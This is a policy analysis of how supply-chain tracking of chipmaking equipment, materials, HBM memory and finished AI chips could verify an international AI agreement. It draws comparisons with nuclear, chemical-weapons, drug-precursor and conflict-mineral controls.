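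A covert fab would need many more suppliers than Khan had, which would give intelligence agencies more people to recruit. An informant at one of the fab's front companies might be more useful than any number of flagged pump orders.

### The aluminium tubes

In 2001, American officials learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of tubes made from a very strong aluminium alloy, and authorities intercepted a shipment in Jordan. Such tubes can serve as the spinning part of a centrifuge. They were 81 millimetres across, and nuclear export controls for this kind of alloy start at 75 millimetres, so buying them broke the UN's rules whatever they were for.

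In October 2002, most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought this unlikely, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. Iraq was already making an artillery rocket from 81-millimetre tubes of the same alloy. The American government still used the tubes as evidence when it argued for war.

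The inspectors who returned to Iraq that November investigated the tubes through interviews, documents and factory visits. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of any use except rockets.

The US Senate intelligence committee found in July 2004 that the information available before the war indicated the tubes were for rockets. The American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, decided that autumn that rockets were the best explanation. The US presidential commission agreed in 2005, and blamed the agencies' misjudgement of Iraq's nuclear programme chiefly on their failure to analyse the tubes correctly.

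More detailed purchase records wouldn't have helped much, because analysts already knew the tubes' alloy, dimensions and approximate quantity, and had some of the tubes to examine. A rocket factory was at least as likely as a centrifuge plant to order tubes of this size, so the order should have made analysts little, if any, more confident that the buyer was building centrifuges.

Orders for lasers or pumps could mislead inspectors looking for a covert fab in the same way. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose that governments search customs records for AI hardware and raw materials. They write that a surge in imports of critical components far above what declared facilities need would indicate non-compliance. Given what happened with the tubes, it seems safer to treat such a surge as a reason to ask for a visit than as proof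 of non-compliance.

### Iran's procurement channel

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran created the closest existing model for an international body that reviews dual-use purchases. Iran could still buy goods on the NSG's lists for civilian purposes, but the UN Security Council had to approve most sales in advance. The Procurement Working Group of the Joint Commission's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017) explains the steps:

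1. The exporter applied to its own government, which sent a proposal to the Security Council. It had to describe the item and name the exporter, the importer, the intended use and the address where the buyer would use it. An Iranian authority signed a certificate of end use.
2. The working group, made up of Iran, the six governments that had negotiated with it and an EU coordinator, had 20 working days to make a recommendation, or 30 with an extension. Approval needed consensus, so Iran helped to judge its own purchases but couldn't push one through.
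3. If the group recommended refusal, any two members could ask the more senior Joint Commission to look again. This took up to 15 more working days.
4. The Security Council decided within another five.

An ordinary request could therefore take five weeks, and a disputed one ten, if everyone met the deadlines. The exporting government also had to have the right to check how the buyer used the goods. Some nuclear items, including certain equipment for light-water reactors, needed only a notification.

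The Iran nuclear deal's procurement channel received few requests. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* counted 16 by mid-June 2017, about a year and a half after the channel opened. King's College London's *Latest report of the UNSG on UNSCR2231* (2018) puts the total a year later at 37. The Security Council had approved 24 and refused 3, states had withdrawn 7, and 3 were still under review. The last 13 requests came from only three countries, according to the UN Security Council (2018).

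The UN Security Council reported that the working group reviewed only five new proposals, all from one state, in the six months after the United States left the agreement in May 2018. The Council's *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (2025) records that the group had met five times in the previous six months, for a total of 99 meetings, and had no proposals under review.

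Analysts disagreed about why the channel was so little used. King's College London attributed this partly to sellers and some national authorities not knowing that the channel existed. Albright and Stricker (2018), in *Iran Nuclear Deal Procurement Channel Update*, were more suspicious, because none of the proposals came from China, through which Iran had often bought such goods illegally. The Washington Institute noted that most requests were for industries such as cars, oil and medicine, and only one or two were for Iran's declared nuclear programme, which should have needed more parts.

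Governments reported some direct evidence of purchases outside the channel. The United Arab Emirates told the UN that it had seized four shipments on their way to Iran: 40 pieces of tungsten, ten capacitors, a titanium rod and an instrument for measuring isotopes and trace elements. The United States reported that carbon fibre and aluminium alloys had reached Iran without approval. Iran answered that the exporter was responsible for applying for approval. But as King's College London pointed out, Iran itself had to certify each listed import, so it could hardly claim not to know about such imports.

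The six known cases don't show how much the channel missed. It also had a gap that seizures would not reveal. The exporting country decided whether an item met the technical specifications for review, and the Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 2)* criticizes the lack of any outside check on that decision. A buyer could ask for a slightly weaker alloy or a slightly less precise machine, and the working group would never hear of it.

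A study drawing on work by Elleman and Fitzpatrick nevertheless calls the channel an effective check on illicit purchases. The best argument for this view is that the channel gave honest buyers a legal way to obtain listed items, so any listed item that arrived without approval was itself a violation. The authorities in the Emirates didn't have to prove what the tungsten was for. An agreement on chips could apply the same rule to lithography machines without having to determine whether each buyer would make AI processors or phone processors.

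### No known major failure, and few tests

Baker reviewed how three groups of treaties are verified: nuclear non-proliferation treaties, treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian missiles, and nuclear test bans. In each group, the strongest system in wide use has had no known major failure. Weaker systems have failed, including NPT safeguards without an Additional Protocol, which missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Those safeguards, however, were not designed to find undeclared sites.

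The successful record is very short. The Additional Protocol dates only from 1997, and Baker knows of just one state, Iran, that pursued weapons while applying it (Iran denies that it did). Across all three groups he counts at most a few serious attempts to cheat. If a system has caught all of *n* attempts, the highest miss rate that is still consistent with this record, at the usual 95 per cent level, is

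1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If inspectors caught all three violations that anyone attempted, their true miss rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show with the same confidence that it was below 10 per cent, they would have to catch 29 cheats in a row, but Baker cites a count of only seven states that have ever pursued nuclear weapons as non-nuclear members of the NPT.

States can also choose whether to accept the Additional Protocol, so those most likely to cheat may not sign. But a system that deterred all cheating would leave a short, clean record like this one.

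Undiscovered violations are another problem. Baker doubts that there have been many, partly because a state that builds a bomb usually wants others to know, as a deterrent. That argument is weaker for a covert fab, because a government with secret AI chips might gain more by using them without telling anyone.

The strongest system also relies on national intelligence agencies. Baker concludes that the IAEA has no comprehensive method of its own for finding undeclared plants and that tips from these agencies appear irreplaceable. The IAEA's inquiries can also take years. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether there were undeclared nuclear material or activities in 60 of the 132 states with both agreements.

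### Where chips are easier and harder

Chipmaking is easier to track than nuclear work in one respect, because it has fewer suppliers. The NSG needs 48 governments to agree, and Khan still found a factory in Malaysia, which wasn't a member. But no ordinary engineering firm could make an EUV mirror from a set of drawings. Baker sketches how inspectors might monitor chipmaking machines, and he considers the challenges of verifying AI agreements manageable with enough preparation. The small number of suppliers supports his view for EUV machines, but it helps less with parts, as the Shenzhen team's second-hand purchases show.

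The most serious disadvantage in tracking chip production is that it has no specific material comparable to uranium. A state that hides its centrifuges still has to obtain uranium, and a few particles on a wall can reveal the programme years later. Nothing that a fab buys or releases identifies it in the same way. Its exhaust contains traces of etching gases, but so does the exhaust of a display factory. Inspectors who suspect a building would have to see the machines, the masks or the chips, and the owner can remove all of those before a visit.

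In nuclear inspections, equipment tracking is a backup to the material accounts. Most of the missed purchases in Iraq mattered because inspectors also had no right to look for undeclared material. Inspectors searching for a covert fab would have no comparable check until the fab had finished its first chips, so they would depend more on equipment tracking.

Civilian trade in chipmaking goods is also far larger. The working group handled 37 proposals for all of Iran in its first two and a half years. Over a few years, a single toolmaker sought about five times as many American licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates. A committee of governments that needed consensus on every pump or laser would quickly fall behind. It could keep up with EUV machines, since ASML sells only a handful a month.

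The last difference is that chipmaking changes faster than nuclear technology. A bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did in 1970, so the IAEA can keep its thresholds for decades. Equipment lists go out of date sooner. The NSG began a full review of its list in 2010, which took three years and produced 54 amendments. A leading chipmaker usually introduces at least one new process in that time, and the amount of computing needed for a dangerous AI system may fall as well. The limits for chipmaking equipment would therefore need updating much more often, by a group that could act without unanimous agreement. But China and the United States would both want a veto over those changes, and either could use it to keep an outdated limit in place.

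## Tracking of precursor chemicals and conflict minerals

Chemical weapons and illegal drugs have no ingredient as distinctive as uranium. They are made from chemicals that legitimate factories also buy, sometimes in thousands of tonnes, so the trade in these chemicals is more like the trade in chipmaking supplies than the uranium trade is. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the UN's drug-control system try to track such widely used goods, as does a US law that requires companies to report where certain metals come from.

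### The chemical lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, monitors their chemical industries. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the treaty as one of the models for their plan to pause large AI training runs.

The OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* describes the treaty's three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have served as weapons or easily could, and that have few or no peaceful uses. One is ricin, which medical researchers use in small amounts. No country may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Schedule 2 chemicals have more civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and water-based inks. Schedule 3 includes bulk industrial chemicals such as phosgene, a poison gas used to make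 polycarbonate plastic, and triethanolamine, a common ingredient of shampoo.

Danger is only one of the criteria for listing a chemical. According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, Schedule 2 is meant for chemicals that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. The lists therefore reflect something like the use share, and the duties become lighter as civilian trade grows. The last column shows how many of the inspectable sites the OPCW visited in 2024.

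| Group | Civilian uses | States declare | Inspections from | Sites inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Medical research, testing of protective gear | Every transfer between countries | All declared sites | 11 of 28 |
| Schedule 2 | Inks, flame retardants, medicines | Sites above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Ten times those amounts | 42 of 229 |
| Schedule 3 | Plastics, pesticides, detergents | Sites making over 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes | 10 of 374 |
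| Unlisted organic chemicals | Much of the chemical industry | Sites making over 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 137 of 4,441 |

The declarations also get less detailed from one schedule to the next. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site requires a site to report how much of a Schedule 2 chemical it made, processed and consumed, and for what purpose. For Schedule 3, only producers have to declare their sites. They can report their output in ranges as wide as 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes, according to the FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a copy of the next part of the treaty. A factory that buys and uses phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, declares nothing. Rules like those for Schedule 3 would be little help against a covert fab, because a fab buys its chemicals.

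Inspections are also rare. At the 2024 rate, inspectors would reach the average Schedule 2 site every five or six years and the average Schedule 3 site every 37 years.

### Declarations that disagree

Governments also send the OPCW their trade figures within 90 days of the end of each year. They give a total for each listed chemical and each partner country, and the OPCW compares the exporter's total with the importer's. It counts a discrepancy if the two differ by more than the threshold for that chemical, or if one country reports a trade above the threshold and the other reports nothing.

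The exporting and importing countries' declarations usually don't match. OPCW (2025) reports that members declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals to one another for 2023, of which 807 were above the threshold. Of those 807, 567 (70 per cent) had discrepancies, involving 89 countries. The rate was similar for 2019, when 581 of 817 transfers didn't match, according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022).

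Most of the known causes of these discrepancies are mundane, and the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists many of them. Officials enter litres instead of kilograms, or kilograms instead of tonnes. Some countries use a comma as the decimal mark, so "1,500 tonnes" there means one and a half tonnes. A cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January can produce a discrepancy in both years. One country may count the whole weight of a mixture while the other counts only the listed chemical in it. Goods also pass through free ports whose governments may not know about them.

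Discrepancies can arise even when everyone follows their national rules. Suppose two countries both tell companies to report only if they trade at least a tonne of a chemical. If some of the exporting firms sell less than that, their government might count 1.2 tonnes, while the government of the larger firms that bought the chemical counts 2.6. OPCW (2017) found that differences of this kind, in how countries had put joint decisions into national law, were the most common cause of discrepancies for 2015. Members had already agreed on guidelines for declaring imports and exports in 2008.

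A discrepancy is therefore very weak evidence of diversion. Even if every diverted shipment produced one, the earlier odds formula gives

1 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.4

so a discrepancy would make diversion only slightly more likely than before. A large gap, or one that returned every year with the same partner, might mean more.

The same governments do much better with Schedule 1 chemicals. For 2023, members declared 29 transfers, and both sides reported 28 of them. There are few transfers, no minimum quantity applies, and governments report each one in advance. American companies must tell the Commerce Department at least 45 days before they import or export any amount, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. Governments declare yearly totals for the other schedules much later. A cargo shipped in January might not appear in a declaration for 15 months, in which time the example fab would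 make 450,000 good processors.

The OPCW can also send inspectors, so discrepancies matter less to it than these figures suggest. Inspectors visited 200 industrial sites in 2024 and recorded no "uncertainties", though 11 visits left issues that needed further attention. After more than half of the visits, they recommended that the declaration include more information.

But routine inspections go to declared sites, and a government with a secret programme can leave sites out. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and has since amended its first declaration 20 times, adding a weapons production plant, four research sites and work on six chemical agents. It made these amendments after a special OPCW team questioned gaps in its account. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the team had raised were still open. Members can also ask for a "challenge inspection" of a site they suspect, but none did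 in 2024.

### Notices before drug precursors leave the country

Drug-control officials can ask about a shipment of precursors, the chemicals used to make drugs, before it leaves the exporting country. A 1988 UN convention controls trade in the most important precursors. Since 2006, the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), an independent body that monitors the drug treaties, has run a website for this trade called PEN Online, short for pre-export notification.

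An authority in the exporting country enters each planned shipment on the website. Its counterpart in the importing country can then check whether the buyer exists and has a legitimate use for that quantity. If not, the importing country can object and the exporting country can hold the shipment.

According to INCB slides, governments have sent about 500,000 notices through the system and now send 30,000 to 35,000 a year. UN News (2026) reports that over 34,000 planned shipments were monitored in 2025, with more than 190 countries and territories taking part.

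The number of shipments the notices stop each year is harder to find, because the Board tends to publicise single cases. Its slides list one from 2025 that involved three tons of a fentanyl precursor. The headline of Global Issues' *UN drug alert stops shipment* (2026) mentions a stopped shipment that could have made 1.6 billion lethal doses of fentanyl. At two milligrams a dose, that is 3.2 tonnes of the drug, so this was probably the same shipment. Stopping one shipment of that size could justify a lot of paperwork, but it doesn't show how many illegal orders got through.

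The importing country's authority also has to read the notice. According to the slides, authorities have viewed 85 per cent of notices. If that rate held in 2025, about 5,000 went unopened. A smuggler who knew which authorities ignore notices could order through a company in one of their countries.

An older INCB report on precursors describes diversion from legitimate international trade as low. The notices are probably part of the reason. Each one covers a single shipment and reaches officials in time to act on it. These officials can visit the buyer, and they generally don't want a drug laboratory in their country.

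However, diversion may also be low because traffickers have found other supplies. Many now use unlisted chemicals, including "designer precursors", which chemists make just different enough from a listed chemical to escape control but easy to convert into it. The lists have grown in response. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, the UN body that decides what to list, added three fentanyl precursors in 2022. In 2024 it added two more, along with 16 precursors of amphetamine-type drugs, according to an INCB press kit (2025). The 16 belong to two chemical families. Listing so many related chemicals at once made it harder for traffickers to switch from one to another, though they can still look for precursors outside those families.

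For unlisted chemicals, governments can send voluntary notices through a second website, PEN Online Light. According to the Board's report for 2024, 66 importing governments regularly receive them (INCB). That is about a third of the number taking part in the main system. Free trade zones are another weak point, according to the Board's report for 2023, because chemicals can be diverted as they pass through.

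### Where the metal in a product came from

Both of these systems rely mainly on governments, whereas the American rules on conflict minerals require companies to trace their supplies back to the source. The rules cover tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, all of which chipmakers use in chips or packages. Armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) sell these minerals or tax the trade in them. Congress noted in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 that the trade was helping to finance violence.

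The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, turned the law into a reporting rule. A company whose products need any of the four metals first makes a "reasonable country-of-origin" inquiry. In practice, it sends its suppliers a questionnaire, and they pass the questions on to their own suppliers. If the answers suggest that the metals came from the DRC or a neighbouring country, the company may have to investigate further and publish what it finds.

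The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, regularly examines a sample of these filings. Many of the companies that investigated further never found the answer:

| Filings from | Companies that investigated but couldn't establish the source |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 67% |
| 2022 | 53% |
| 2023 | 62% |

The figures come from GAO (2016) for the first year and from two later reports, both called *Conflict Minerals*, for 2022 and 2023. They are estimates, so part of the change between years may be noise, but eight years of practice clearly didn't solve the problem. Companies found it even harder to answer the question Congress cared about most, which was whether their minerals had benefited armed groups. In 2015, about 97 per cent of the companies that investigated further couldn't answer it.

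One reason is the length of the chain. Ore passes from a mine through traders and exporters to a smelter, which may melt ore from many mines together. The metal then goes through several manufacturers before it reaches the company that files the report. Suppose there are six steps and the origin gets lost independently at each. For 38 per cent of companies to succeed, the rate in 2023, each step would have to pass on correct information about 85 per cent of the time:

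0.85⁶ ≈ 0.38

A chain of fairly reliable suppliers can still fail most of the time, and the problem is worse for real companies because they have many chains for each metal. Smuggling adds false information, especially for gold, which is valuable in small amounts and easy to melt down.

The rule also puts little pressure on companies to find the answer. Kavanagh's *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* points out that a company that discovers it has paid for conflict minerals only has to report it. The number of companies filing fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022. According to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), companies still had to file for 2025 by 1 June 2026, but the SEC's relief from enforcement of some due diligence duties also remained in force.

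According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Conflict Minerals Requirements Haven't Improved Peace in DRC, Report Says*, GAO found that the rule had not improved peace and security in the DRC and had probably had no effect in neighbouring countries. Peace is a harsh test of the rule, since wars have many causes, and the people GAO interviewed credited the rule with making the problem better known. The low tracing rate is more relevant to a search for covert fabs.

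### One chip input under each set of rules

EUV photoresist is a good material for comparing the three sets of rules because it has few makers and few legitimate buyers. The table shows roughly how each set would apply to it.

| Rules copied from | Who would declare | What they would declare | What would raise a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Governments on both sides, using company records | Yearly trade between each pair of countries, and use at each fab | The two trade totals differ by more than a threshold |
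| Drug precursor notices | The exporting government | The buyer, quantity and date of each shipment, in advance | The importing government doesn't know the buyer or doubts its need |
| Conflict minerals | Companies that sell products containing chips | The origin of the resist that their chipmakers used | A company can't name the origin |

The chemical rules would need substantial changes to help detect a covert fab. Governments don't have to declare mixtures containing 30 per cent or less of most Schedule 2 chemicals. Photoresist is mostly solvent, so it would be exempt if the list named only its active ingredient. The thresholds are also a problem, because the example fab would use about half a tonne of resist a year, at 40 litres a month. A discrepancy of that size would show up under a 100-kilogram threshold but not under a one-tonne threshold.

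But a state that imported resist for a covert fab could avoid a discrepancy by reporting the same total as the exporter and adding the missing half tonne to the consumption of a declared fab. Comparing two sets of records works best when the two sides have no reason to give the same false account. It would be more useful against a smuggler who diverted a cargo to a third country, because the official buyer's government would then report less than the exporter.

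Notices before shipment suit photoresist better. If suppliers made weekly deliveries to 40 addresses, they would send about 2,100 notices a year, a small fraction of the number PEN Online handles. No minimum quantity would be necessary, and an order from a new address would prompt questions before the resist left Japan.

An agreement on chips couldn't copy the drug system's reliance on the importing government to vouch for buyers. That reliance makes sense when the suspect is a criminal gang, but if the suspect is the government itself, its officials will confirm that the buyer is genuine. The notice would have to go to other members or an international body as well. That body could compare each delivery address with the register of EUV machines and ask why a place without a machine needed the resist. It could also question a fab that ordered far more than its machines could use, though it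 would miss a surplus of a few per cent.

Chipmakers would worry about confidentiality, because resist deliveries reveal how busy a fab is. The OPCW's record on confidentiality is encouraging. One country that declared chemical weapons asked the OPCW to keep its name confidential, and OPCW reports still call it only "a State Party".

Rules modelled on conflict-mineral reporting would miss a covert fab that supplies only its own government, because such a fab has no customer who files reports. Under these rules, companies trace materials back through their suppliers. A phone company, for example, could ask its chipmaker where the photoresist came from and get an accurate answer, since the supply chain is short. To find a covert fab, inspectors need to trace photoresist forward from its maker to its users.

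An agreement would also have to prepare for substitutes. A new EUV resist is much harder to develop than a designer precursor, but chipmakers can already choose between types. The toolmaker Lam Research offers a resist that a machine deposits from gases, which a list of liquid resists would leave out. A safer list would define the controlled goods by function, as anything that records a pattern from 13.5-nanometre light, though this still wouldn't cover the ordinary resists that SMIC uses.

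## Tracking memory, packaging and finished chips instead

An agreement could skip gases, pumps and photoresist and start tracking at the point where a processor is joined to its memory. Phones and cars use hardly any of the types of memory and packaging found in AI chips, and four companies supply nearly all of both. If inspectors can count those parts, they have little reason to track helium as well. The main weakness is that a covert fab might not buy these parts from anyone.

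### How a processor becomes an AI chip

HBM starts as ordinary DRAM on a wafer. The memory maker etches thousands of tiny holes through the silicon, fills them with copper and grinds the wafer thin. It then stacks eight or more of these chips, and the copper carries data between them. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data connections, far more than a circuit board could fit in the same space.

Packaging solves that problem with an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries only wiring. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the processor and its HBM stacks sit side by side on the interposer. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron then build the finished packages into servers, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

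SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM, and TSMC does most of the packaging. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, measures concentration by adding the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly such as ASML's in EUV machines would score 10,000 (100²). Packaging scores 8,100 because TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market, and HBM scores 4,174.

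The table compares these inputs with the earlier ones. Its usage figures are Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, except the silicon share, which comes from the earlier calculation. The last column is based on the assumptions that each processor needs five HBM stacks at $200 each and that one interposer wafer yields 30 packages.

| Input | Main suppliers | Share used by the four designers in 2025 | Example fab's share of world supply |
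|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | Five firms, 90% | 0.3%, for processors only | 0.01% |
| 3–5 nm processor wafers | TSMC, about 90% | About 12% | 0.4% |
| HBM, by value | Three firms, nearly all | Over 90% | 1% |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC, about 90% | Over 90% | 1.4% |

A later Epoch AI estimate puts the four designers' share of packaging at 80 to 85 per cent after TSMC expanded its capacity. AI's true share is probably higher, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* leaves out designers such as Meta, Microsoft and Huawei. The four designers' shares of HBM and packaging are probably similar in 2026, but their share of processor wafers is rising as their designs move to TSMC's 3 nanometre-class process. All three HBM makers were effectively sold out in May, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses industry estimates that TSMC's packaging capacity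 will grow from 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 90,000–110,000 a year later.

HBM is also easier to count than silicon or photoresist. The stacks are separate objects, and buyers already keep careful records of them because memory is so expensive. It made up 63 per cent of the cost of AI chip components by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares*.

American export rules already single out HBM. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), they cover memory whose bandwidth, divided by the area of the package or stack, exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack moves about 819 gigabytes a second and covers roughly 110 square millimetres, so its figure is about 7. The threshold separates HBM3 from the memory in gaming graphics cards, which falls below 1, but no one has found a comparable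 test for helium.

### Following the finished chip

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart think that tracking AI chips from production would probably be more useful between rival countries than monitoring data centres alone. A state could hide a data centre, but it would still need chips to put in it.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes site visits, video tours and a delay-based location check that inspectors can use to check on a chip after its sale. For the location check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. The check is of little use for a chip that is still in a warehouse or on a ship.

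*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that American export controls rest on the assumption that governments can verify who uses a chip, and for what, after its sale. The controls provide no way to do this. Avellar's methods would fill part of that gap for chips that a known company sold to a known buyer. They wouldn't help with a covert fab's chips, which nobody would have registered and which would never respond to the server.

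### What the treaty drafts would monitor

Two closely related proposals would begin monitoring at the later stages of production. One is a draft treaty published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the other is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, November 2025). Both suggest starting with HBM production, processor fabrication, packaging, testing and server assembly, along with key inputs such as EUV machines. Neither suggests starting with gases or cleanroom filters.

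Under the November text, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the fab until its owner installed it in a declared data centre. Member states would announce transfers at least 14 days ahead and update their registers of AI chips at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that an owner couldn't write chips off and keep them. If inspectors couldn't monitor a plant, it would have to stop making AI chips.

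Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent, because it let inspectors weigh vehicles leaving certain missile plants and X-ray some of them. They acknowledge that chips are harder to inspect, since nobody can tell from the outside what a chip does. Chips are also much smaller than missiles. Inspectors at a missile plant could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile, but a van could carry thousands of AI chips.

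The November text restricts machines much more tightly than chips. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but would need the consent of both the United States and China to buy the machines used to make them. The two governments would consider the risk that the buyer might divert the machines or leave the agreement. They could also limit the world's yearly production of AI chips.

Scher and colleagues justify the difference by how long each purchase matters. They say AI chips typically last only a few years, while a fab can keep replacing them. If chips last four years, the example fab could maintain a stock of

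360,000 × 4 = 1.44 million

A state that bought 360,000 chips and then lost access to the market would have none left after four years.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because owners mostly retire AI chips when better ones come out. The same agreement would restrict research into faster AI chips, so old ones would stay useful for longer. If 5 to 10 per cent of the chips failed each year, 35 to 60 per cent would still work after ten years. The machines would still matter more than any single shipment of chips, but Scher and colleagues underestimate how long a hidden stock of chips could last under their own rules.

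The distinction between AI and non-AI equipment is a bigger problem. The November text leaves trade between members in "non-AI" equipment for advanced chips unrestricted, but the same immersion DUV machine can print both car chips and AI processors, as SMIC's fabs have shown. Scher and colleagues avoid a similar problem with chips by measuring a cluster's total computing power instead of sorting chips into AI and non-AI. They leave the full list of restricted equipment to an annex, which would have a large gap if it didn't cover immersion machines.

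### If a violation needs fewer chips

Koopmanschap and Barten expect machine tracking to become more valuable as fewer chips are needed for a violation and smaller covert fabs become feasible. They think chip tracking would keep working because inspectors follow every chip individually.

The number of chips needed for a violation could fall quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a violation that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 3,700 in three years. At the yields assumed earlier, a plant that processed ten wafers a month would make 300 good processors a month. It would need 28 years to make 100,000 and about a year to make 3,700.

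But a fab that makes fewer chips doesn't need proportionally fewer machines. The example fab would use only about a quarter of the capacity of one older EUV machine. A plant a hundredth of the size would still need an EUV machine, and machines for etching, deposition and most other steps. Smaller plants do become useful, as Koopmanschap and Barten say, but they would be only a little easier to equip.

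A covert fab would need even less equipment if it used a simpler manufacturing process. Nvidia's V100, an AI chip from 2017, uses a 12 nanometre-class process and has about an eighth of the computing speed of an H100. The fab would need about 29,000 V100s to match 3,700 H100s. At the example fab's rate, it could make them in less than a month, with fewer repeated exposures and better yields than with a 5 nanometre process. Machine tracking would therefore matter more as the number of machines needed fell, but it would also become less precise, because many ordinary fabs own machines that can make 12 nanometre chips.

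Koopmanschap and Barten consider existing chips the harder problem. They report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China, and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. Further research could probably trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

The example fab would need nearly three years to make a million processors. The hidden chips would also be ready on the day the agreement began. Satellites can find most unconcealed sites with 10,000 or more H100s, but 100 H100s fit in a shipping container with no unusual cooling equipment. If inspectors could pay for only one search, looking for existing chips would be the better choice in the first few years.

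That may change if the agreement lasts for decades, as Scher and colleagues intend. The hidden chips would fail over time, and a covert fab would become one of the few ways to replace them. If 10 per cent failed each year, only about 120,000 of the million would still work after 20 years, fewer than the example fab makes in five months. Upstream tracking would therefore be most useful late in an agreement, but inspectors would have to set up the registers early, while they could still locate the machines.

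### A fab that does everything itself

Tracking at the later stages catches a covert fab only if the fab deals with outsiders, for example by ordering HBM, sending processors to TSMC for packaging or using a known server maker. A careful state could avoid all of these.

Packaging would be the easiest step to bring in-house. An interposer's wiring is much coarser than a processor's, so older lithography machines can print it. At 30 packages to a wafer, the example fab would need 1,000 interposer wafers a month. Assembly would probably ruin some processors and memory at first, because attaching everything correctly takes practice, but the state wouldn't have to beat TSMC on price.

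HBM would be harder to make, because the state would need a DRAM fab as well. It might simply buy the memory before anyone started counting. According to Epoch AI, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, as new American controls approached. The example fab would use

360,000 × 5 = 1.8 million stacks a year

so that one month's shipment could supply it for almost four years. Chinese companies have presumably used many of those stacks since, but the episode shows how quickly a country can stock up when it sees a restriction coming.

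Using ordinary memory would remove the need for HBM, and largely for advanced packaging too, because ordinary memory has few enough connections to fit on a normal circuit board. Nvidia sells a data-centre AI chip, the L40S, that uses the same type of memory as gaming graphics cards and has about a quarter of an H100's memory bandwidth. Processors like this would spend more time waiting for data, and large AI models would have to be split among more of them. Scher and colleagues nonetheless think that memory matters less overall than the number of operations a chip performs each second. A covert fab using ordinary memory would therefore avoid two of the best later tracking points, and a government might accept the slower chips.

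Weaker processors would also slow the state down. Nvidia's A100, made with a 7 nanometre-class process, has about 32 per cent of the H100's computing speed. If the example fab made chips like the A100, its yearly output would equal about 114,000 H100s, so it would need nearly 11 months to match the 100,000 H100s in the hidden training run described earlier. If it made chips like the V100, it would need a little over two years. These delays are long, but upstream tracking would be the only kind of tracking that could reveal the fab during them, because no chip would pass through a monitored plant.

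### How much warning each method gives

Even if later-stage tracking detects a covert fab, it may do so very late. The table shows a possible timeline for the example fab. The last two times come from Epoch AI's estimates for commercial chips, and the others are assumptions.

| Event | What inspectors might notice | Months before the first finished chips |
|---|---|---|
| Construction starts | A large building with heavy foundations | 30 |
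| Machines arrive | A gap in the machine register | 15 |
| Trial production starts | Orders for resist, gases and spare parts | 12 |
| First good wafers leave the line | Nothing, unless they are inside | 2–3 |
| Packaging starts | Orders for HBM or packaging | 2 |

The fab would then need a little over three months to make 100,000 processors. Other governments would have about five months before the state could assemble its cluster if inspectors noticed the fab's first HBM order, and about 18 months if inspectors noticed a missing lithography machine. Eighteen months is enough time to demand an inspection, argue about the answer and impose sanctions before the fab has produced anything useful.

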